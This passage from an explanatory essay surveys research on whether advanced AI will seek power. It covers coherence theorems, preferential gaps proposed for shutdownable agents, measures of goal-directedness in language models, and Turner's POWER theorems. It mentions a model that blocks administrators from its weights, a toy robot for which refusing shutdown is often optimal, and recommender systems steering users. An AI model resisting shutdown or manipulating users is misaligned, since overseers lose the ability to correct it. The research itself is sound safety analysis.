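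In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains that an agent could always have had a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

We can show that any system maximises some utility function by defining one over whole histories that adds a point for each step at which the system does what its policy prescribes. Over 100 steps, following the policy scores 100, and departing from it even once scores at most 99, so the system maximises this function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that awards a point for each twitch.

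The fruit trader also turns out to be a maximiser. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) describes a similar trader, for which the utility of a fruit depends on when the trader has it. It might value a banana more than an apple at the first step, and an apple more than cherries at the third. On this description, its preferences are not circular, and it received what it paid for.

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to get a faster processor because its utility function counts wins. The twitching robot's utility function gives it no reason to get one, or to get most other things that power could provide. So knowing that a system maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict whether it will seek power until we restrict what its utility function can depend on.

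Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, restores a connection by assigning value only to the final state, not to the steps along the way. Some behaviour then conflicts with every interesting utility function. Suppose only a robot's final location counts. If it moves from the hall to the kitchen and from the kitchen to the hall whenever it could have stayed put, it can't prefer either room.

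Training might impose this restriction on real systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase its total reward, and a reward function determines its reward for each state or action. If a coding system gets a reward only when its finished program works, going round in circles will lose it reward, and training will tend to remove the habit. But *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that coherence arguments assume a reward function that depends only on outcomes. Developers can also penalise an action itself, such as lying, however good its results. Such training doesn't push a system to abandon an absolute rule whenever breaking it would lead to a better outcome.

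Grace gave a different reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether somebody could invent preferences that fit its behaviour. If the fruit trader cares only about fruit and money, it has wasted three dollars, even though the same trades would have suited a creature that enjoys swapping. The trader therefore has a reason to change, and Grace concluded that coherence arguments describe a force toward goal-directed behaviour.

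This argument seems right about a system that already has preferences about outcomes, but it gives no reason to think that a system without them, like the twitching robot, would acquire them. It also depends on there being a fact about what a system wants apart from what it does. Realists about agency accept that there is such a fact, but the idea is harder to make sense of if we attribute desires only to predict behaviour.

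### Options that an agent can't compare

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes an earlier step. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that theorems show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that somebody whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

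That leaves money pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley concentrates on completeness, the assumption that an agent offered two options must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. An agent could instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Completeness can seem to need no argument because the agent has to do something, but an agent with a preferential gap can still act.

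You can tell a preferential gap from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well still leave you with no preference. You then have a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences. The album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, but the egg with the dollar must have a higher utility because you prefer it to the egg alone.

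An agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, and can't compare the album with either. It starts with the egg and the dollar. If somebody offers to swap both for the album, the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has to the album. If somebody then offers to swap the album for the egg alone, it may accept again for the same reason. It then has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both by refusing to trade.

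This agent's preferences, unlike the fruit trader's, allowed each swap without requiring it. The agent can therefore protect itself with a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A-plus for B, it will keep the album rather than take A. Under this rule, it will always end up with either A-plus or B.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would not turn down gold if that would leave it with only silver and bronze to choose from, both of which the rule would then forbid.

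The problem also affects the arguments for the other axioms. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those three arguments don't apply to it as they stand.

Shah objected that at least one coherence theorem exists, and gave a short one. Suppose that for any two states of the world, an agent has a price it would pay to switch from one to the other, and that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand money to go from Z back to X. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to maximise expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness,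 as Shah acknowledged, because it gives every pair of states a price. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. They agreed that coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous, and that there are other plausible arguments for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed.

Some decision theorists had already rejected completeness as a requirement of rationality, including Richard Bradley in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). But Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave, rather than how they decide. This view has some merit. An observer couldn't tell an agent that follows Thornley's rule and ends up with the album from one that slightly preferred the album all along, because the two would differ only in what they might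 have done instead.

### Would an agent fill in the gaps?

Preferential gaps could greatly affect whether an AI seeks power. Thornley has proposed using them to design agents that willingly shut down when somebody presses a button. Roughly, an agent that can't compare being switched off with staying on has less reason to spend resources to prevent either. The proposal would fail if capable agents tended to get rid of their gaps.

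Wentworth and Lorell argue that they would, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members all have a veto. In their example, two people called David and John share a pizza and get several chances to exchange it for one with a different topping. They accept an exchange only if both prefer the new topping. These are their utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
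|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract to give up these two vetoes. The committee would then rank all five toppings as a single utility maximiser would, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

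The contract might be unfair if one kind of offer came up much more often than the other. They can fix this by dropping each veto at random, with the odds set so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before. If the contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 units of utility on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to modify itself in the same way. The agent might not have to do so deliberately, because a designer, evolution or the training process could complete its preferences instead.

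They present this as a sketch and list several gaps in it. One is that David and John ignore the future when deciding on an exchange but think ahead when signing the contract. Another is that they must share the same beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no odds that both would accept.

Sami Petersen answered with a set of proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another available plan. If several plans remain, it picks any that was also not worse than another plan available when it made its earlier choices. Petersen proved that such an agent avoids dominated strategies even when it is uncertain about what will happen, so it can avoid a sure loss while its preferences stay incomplete. The pizza committee can still gain on average from its contract, but that gain depends on treating the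 agent as several members with their own utilities, and an agent with incomplete preferences need not contain such members.

Petersen also considered whether following the rule would gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. When unexpected options keep appearing, the agent's past choices can restrict its later ones. Petersen proved that this effect has a limit, which depends on how many options the agent can't compare with one another, and that some gaps always remain. For the shutdown proposal, though, how the agent behaves after choosing a plan may matter as much as whether it had a preference beforehand, because an agent that has arbitrarily settled on a plan in which it stays on could also be a problem.

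Even if capable agents can keep gaps in their preferences, training might not produce such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers who collect human preferences to train AI systems generally make people choose between two alternatives and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. A system that learns from such data to score answers will have a complete ranking of them, because any two scores can be compared. This pushes the system toward complete preferences, but only over the things it scores. A chatbot could rank all possible replies to a question about cooking without having any ranking of possible futures for humanity.

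An agent that tried to repair its own preferences might also fail. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. But it now prefers bananas to pears, and it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace guesses that most repairs would work better than this, but does not know.

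### How much avoiding exploitation is worth

Bales accepts that developers will work extremely hard to make AI systems competent, and that this will probably make the systems harder to exploit, but he doubts it will make them immune. One reason is that nobody has shown that breaking the continuity axiom leads to a guaranteed loss. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or 0.001% risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return for each penny.

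Immunity to money pumps is also less useful than it looks. A money pump only works if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and can offer the right trades. Most real exploitation uses other methods. Fraudsters give false information, investors profit from knowing more than others, and governments make threats. A perfect expected utility maximiser could fall victim to any of these, so developers might protect a system better by teaching it about fraud than by making its preferences consistent.

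Successful organisations seem to tolerate the risk. Suppose that on a three-member company board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board's majority preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because this kind of exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages.

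Full coherence may also require too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a function can either approximately maximise it, or obey the axioms and give up on doing even approximately well by it. In the second case, becoming more coherent makes the agent less effective, contrary to what coherence arguments lead us to expect.

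Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems some way toward expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. An AI system that trades shares thousands of times a day will probably stop paying for series of trades that leave it where it started. The same pressure would have little effect on how it ranks distant futures, because nobody is offering it trades in those. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends heavily on preferences like these, because an agent that would disempower humanity for its goal must keep to that goal in circumstances far from anything in its training.

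Researchers can still study power-seeking by assuming that an agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Christian Tarsney does this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but he calls it a "substantive assumption" and doubts that optimisation must produce such agents. To apply such results to a real AI system, we need separate evidence that the system behaves closely enough to the model and that power would help it get what it values.

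## Can goal-directedness be measured?

One way to get such evidence would be to measure how goal-directed a system is. Since 2018, several research groups, most with members at DeepMind, have proposed formal ways to do this. They largely start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict its behaviour, and try to replace the observer's judgement with a calculation.

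### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device model gives rules for responding to inputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent model gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it.

The calculation takes a record of what the system observed and did, and finds how probable that record is under agent models and under device models, averaging over many possible rules and several possible goals. It starts from even odds between the two kinds of model and gives the probability that the system is an agent. For example, if the record has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent models and 1 in 9,000 under the device models, the system is 90% likely to be an agent.

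Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four balloons. The agent models had one possible goal for each balloon. The device models chose each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was nearly 1,000 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. The agent models also fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest route took 36, because simple reactions don't explain well how it reached a place that is hard to get to. The device models fitted better when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither kind of model predicted its moves well.

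In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then went to a different one. Agent models with a single fixed goal explained this much worse than the device models, but agent models that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it much better. So the answer depends on which agents and devices the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability.

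The thermostat is a borderline case for them, because the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as simple as the rule "if it is below 20 degrees, turn on the heating". They contrast it with the part of AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. That part only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its numerical weights.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

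A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, so a method that looks only at what the rock does might mistake it for an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to Orseau's approach and instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

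Their main example is a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. It can set off left or right, and it goes the way it intended 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese 70% of the time, either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. If the mouse wants the cheese and has learned about the change, it will set off to the left and still succeed 70% of the time. A mouse with a mere habit of setting off to the right will succeed only 30% of the time.

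This method requires a list of variables and experiments that change how each variable depends on the others. It produces a diagram that labels some variables as an agent's decisions and others as things it values. The method can also separate final goals from instrumental ones. Researchers could change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. In principle, researchers could use the same kind of experiment to find out whether an AI system values money or influence as a final goal.

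Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in cold weather even if the heater started to cool the room. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system's training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces usually doesn't, because the policy can no longer adapt. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are also fixed after training, but a model may change what it does when a user tells it that one of its tools now works differently.

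Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises expected utility, even in the unusual situations the experiments create. The proof therefore doesn't cover pseudo-agents or agents with preferential gaps. The procedure can also make mistakes when another assumption fails. For example, if a person and a robot have exactly the same aim, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

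The result also depends on which variables researchers include. If they left out the cheese, the diagram would show the mouse valuing its position. A researcher who studied an AI system's income but not what it spent the money on could similarly mistake income for the system's goal.

### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. They also object that Kenton's procedure requires distinguishing ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary ones behave. A modeller can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

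Their measure takes a system's policy, access to its environment, and a utility function the system might be pursuing. It compares the system with a noisy optimiser, which favours options with higher utility but sometimes chooses worse ones. The score is how much better the best-fitting noisy optimiser predicts the system's behaviour than chance does.

Here is the calculation for a single choice. A mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 90% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The noisy optimiser has a rationality parameter, β, and goes toward the cheese with probability

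> e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0, the optimiser chooses the cheese half the time, and it does so more often as β grows. The optimiser that best predicts this mouse also chooses the cheese 90% of the time, which requires a β of about 1.10.

We then take the logarithm of the probability each predictor gave to the mouse's move, and average it over all the mouse's moves. The optimiser gives a probability of 0.9 to the move the mouse makes 90% of the time, and 0.1 to the other. The chance predictor gives 0.5 to each.

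> Noisy optimiser: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33
> Chance: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
> Score: −0.33 − (−0.69) ≈ 0.37 (after rounding)

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
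| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.37 |

The last mouse avoids the cheese as reliably as the third one seeks it, so the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score depends on the task. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options but 6.9 for ten such choices, because a longer task gives more chances to see evidence of a goal. A higher score on a longer task therefore doesn't mean the system is more determined.

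If researchers don't know which goal to test, they can search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. This could bring back the problem that every behaviour fits some utility function, even that of the robot that only twitches. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers choose which outcomes the utility function may depend on, and leave out the system's own actions. If the function could depend on those actions, any policy that never acts at random could get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. Researchers would need to choose some effect of the text, such as what a user does after reading it.

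A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. But a low score can also mean that researchers tested the wrong outcome, so it doesn't prove that a system has no goals.

They tested the measure on a small simulated grid, where a system has to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushes it toward a cliff. Scores fell toward zero as they made the system's moves more random. They also scored policies that were optimal for goals of different sizes. The score for the true goal was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four squares. A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well at it, and success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it.

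When they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 for every size of goal. The optimal route went to the nearest goal squares, so a system that was optimal for a broad goal looked as though its goal was only those squares.

A more serious weakness for our purposes is that the measure describes behaviour only in situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that Kenton's method of changing the environment might help to distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour. Calculating the measure may also be infeasible in large environments, and their own experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

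### Can't or won't?

If a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. (Tom Everitt also worked on the two previous papers.) They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

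> (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose random choices produce towers of blocks with an average height of 15 cm, and a model skilled enough to average 19 cm actually averages 18 cm. It achieves 3 cm of a possible 4 cm improvement over random choices, so its score is 0.75. A clumsier model that could average only 17 cm, and does, would score 1. Comparing each model with its own ability solves a problem with the mouse score, which would be lower for a keen mouse with a poor sense of smell.

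The difficulty is finding out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues broke larger tasks into small ones and tested each model on those. They then ran 10,000 simulations per task to predict how well the model would do if it applied the same skills to the whole task. In one task, a model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement of a block's height was typically off by about 10%, but the model could measure any number of times. The matching small task was to estimate the height of one block.

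In another task, the model had to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. A fourth task combined the other three.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results couldn't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

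The length of the conversation didn't explain most of this. Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, but it still fell far short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of each model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but couldn't evaluate them systematically because these models often made up the environment's responses.

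This interpretation assumes that the models understand how the small tasks fit together, which their written reasoning nearly always showed, and that small tasks take less motivation than large ones. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short, it could skip measurements to pursue that goal instead, and a low score would then reflect a conflict between goals.

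### Reading a map inside a model

Researchers can sometimes check whether a mistaken move made sense given what the system believed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on text maps of square grids. The model had to move one step at a time to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

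The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a familiar layout.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks that predict some fact from another network's internal activity. Their best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It tended to blur the positions of the model and the goal across neighbouring squares, but its top predictions were on average less than two squares from the true positions, even on the largest grids. About 82% of the model's moves were optimal on the map recovered by the probe, and so were about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from the model's poor picture of the grid and not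 from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but some of those matches could be luck. Two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so an error in the recovered map will sometimes make a bad move look good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered one, at about 87%. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the recovered maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, although this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

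They also tried to read the model's plans from its activity. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe predicted that move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. From activity recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the earlier activity contained some information about later moves, but not much.

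The experiments also don't show that the model used the map the probe found. When Arghal and colleagues changed the model's internal activity to match a grid with a different start or goal, its choices shifted only if they changed every layer at once, even though probes could read the map from a single layer.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they base much of their case on variations of the mouse example. In one, the maze has no cheese, so every route is equally good and we can't tell a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering. They say this makes MacDermott's definition too permissive, because any system would count as directed toward any goal outside its influence.

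That seems wrong about the score itself, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero in such cases. But zero is also wrong for a mouse that is searching hard. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt's method could help, because it accounts for what a system is able to do. However, its formula is undefined here, because it divides by zero when the best possible effort achieves no more than random wandering.

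Other methods do better. Following Kenton and colleagues, we could put cheese in the maze and see whether the mouse changes course. Following Arghal and colleagues, we could try to find out where the mouse believes the cheese is and check whether it is heading there. So unreachable goals are a good reason not to rely on watching a system in one environment, but they don't show that measurement is impossible.

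The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want it now or later. However precisely we describe a goal, we can always add another condition that fits everything the mouse has done so far. MacDermott's grid experiment illustrates this, because the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one for which the policy was optimal. Experiments such as swapping the cheese for bread can rule out alternatives, but only those we think of. Arghal and colleagues don't solve this problem, since they chose the goal themselves and put it in the prompt.

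How much this matters depends on what we want to predict. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights. It might want to finish its current task without interruption, or to prevent anyone from ever changing it. Both goals explain what it did, but they lead to very different predictions about what it will do after the task. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't need an exact goal. If a company wants to sell as many cars as possible, we can predict that it will want money without knowing which model of car it prefers to sell.

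Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that want the same piece of cheese. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To choose well, each mouse has to consider what the other expects it to do, and so on. MacDermott's measure assumes that a single agent acts in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Methods from game theory can handle several agents, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

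Everitt and Arghal only test models working alone. Kenton's method allows for several agents, but it assumes that each responds optimally to the others. These limits matter for predictions about power, since power over people involves other agents by definition. But they are limits of our methods. Even if it is hard to calculate what two mice will do, there may still be a fact about whether they want the cheese.

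Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside systems will help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because many different arrangements of weights can achieve the same goal, so there is no common pattern to find.

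Arghal's probes did detect something, but only in the activity of a single model, and their targets were its position, surroundings and next moves. The two results are compatible because a probe may be able to find one particular model's goal even if no probe can recognise that goal in every network.

Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper point is that these scores describe how well a model of an agent fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is fair, and Orseau and colleagues say something similar about their own method. But the scores aren't arbitrary, because two researchers who choose the same outcomes and the same noisy optimiser will both give the mouse 0.37. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures entirely, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and to study how systems behave over time in realistic simulations with other agents.

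### Would a high score predict power-seeking?

A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, even though it isn't seeking power. The score measures how reliably the mouse pursues an outcome with the options it has. It doesn't depend on how large the goal is, how far into the future the goal extends, or whether the mouse would use new options if it had them. The other measures have the same limitation. In Ngo's terms, a system could score high on any of them with very little scale or self-awareness.

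Everitt and colleagues make a weaker claim, that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for using unethical or unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal. They point out that many moral rules require people to be only partly goal-directed. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud.

An honest model scores less than 1 under their formula if it could raise its profits by committing fraud, because full use of its abilities would include fraud. A full score would be alarming in that setting. The tasks with blocks offered no such opportunity, so a full score there shows only that the model was diligent. A low score isn't reassuring either, because a model might neglect the goal in its prompt while pursuing another one.

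One of MacDermott's theorems applies to systems that can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, such as their situation tomorrow. If such a system looks goal-directed toward the distant outcome, it must look at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate state. We therefore don't have to wait years to find evidence of long-term goals. But the theorem doesn't let us predict which intermediate state the system will aim for. A system that can affect the future only through its bank balance may aim to keep the balance high, or it may aim to spend everything today.

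Kenton's method can be more informative, because it can test directly for influence over people. Recommendation systems may push users toward extreme views, because such users' clicks are easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and others proposed rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues found that this might not work. If the user model is built from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model, and the system will adapt its recommendations. They interpret this as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. They analyzed a diagram and did not test a real system, but their analysis concerns one of the kinds of power on Carlsmith's list.

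Arghal and colleagues observed a very small version of instrumental behaviour. In some of their grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key it needed in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key.

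They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it sometimes acquired something that is often useful without working out whether it would be useful in that case. A system could learn similar associations with money or access to computers, which would lead to different predictions from Bostrom's argument. It might collect resources it has no use for and overlook an unfamiliar source of power that would help it a great deal.

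## What do the theorems about reward-maximising agents prove?

Bostrom's argument concerns systems that work out what would help them reach their goals. Several researchers have tried to turn it into mathematics by describing an agent that always makes the best possible choice and attempting to prove that this choice usually involves gaining or keeping power. Most of this work builds on a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

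### Putting a number on power

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In these theorems, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent collects a state's reward for every step it spends there.

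Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. With a discount rate (written γ) of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, a reward two steps away counts for 81%, and so on. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this model a goal is a reward function, and the value of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from there. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, averages this value over many possible reward functions. It leaves out the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer do anything about that, and it rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

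> POWER of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (value of the state − reward for being there now)

POWER is roughly the reward per step that the agent could collect from the next step onward, averaged over the goals it might have. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can collect 0.8 at every step forever, the state has a value of 8. Subtracting the present reward of 0.8 leaves 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8.

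Suppose somebody orders a robot to shut down. If it obeys, it enters a state called Off and stays there forever. If it refuses, it waits for one step and then takes up a permanent post in either the kitchen or the garden. We don't know what the robot values, so we draw a reward for each state at random, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. (A high reward for Off means that the robot would like to be off.)

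Once the robot is in Off, it gets that state's reward whatever it does, which is 1/2 on average. While it is waiting, it can still pick the better of two posts, and the higher of two such random rewards averages 2/3. Staying on therefore has a POWER of 2/3, against 1/2 for shutting down. If later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, the waiting step hardly matters, and shutting down is optimal only when Off has the highest reward of the three permanent states. Each is equally likely to have it, so shutting down is optimal for one reward function in three.

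Shutdown is more likely to be optimal for a robot that cares less about the future. In this example the probability is 1/2 − γ/6, which is 35% when γ is 0.9 and 50% for a robot that looks only one step ahead. Extra options make shutdown less likely to be optimal. If a far-sighted robot had nine posts to choose from, staying on would have a POWER of 9/10, and shutdown would be optimal 10% of the time.

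### What "most reward functions" means

These numbers change if we draw the rewards differently. Here are some alternatives for the far-sighted robot with two posts:

| How we draw the rewards | POWER of Off | POWER of staying on | Chance that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent and uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |
| The same, but kitchen and garden always get equal rewards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
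| Off always gets 0.9, the rest are uniform | 0.90 | 0.67 | 81% |
| The kitchen always gets 0.9, the rest are uniform | 0.50 | 0.91 | 9.5% |
| The garden always gets 0.9, the rest are uniform | 0.50 | 0.91 | 9.5% |

In the third row, shutting down is usually the best choice and has more POWER than staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards in this way, so they count permutations to define another sense in which most reward functions favour staying on.

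A permutation keeps the same rewards but changes which states get them. The last three rows of the table are permutations of one another, since each gives a reward of 0.9 to one permanent state and random rewards to the other two. Turner and colleagues imagine the permutations voting, and here staying on wins by two votes to one. We can also permute a single reward function. If the rewards for the three permanent states are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them, and Off gets the 10 in only two.

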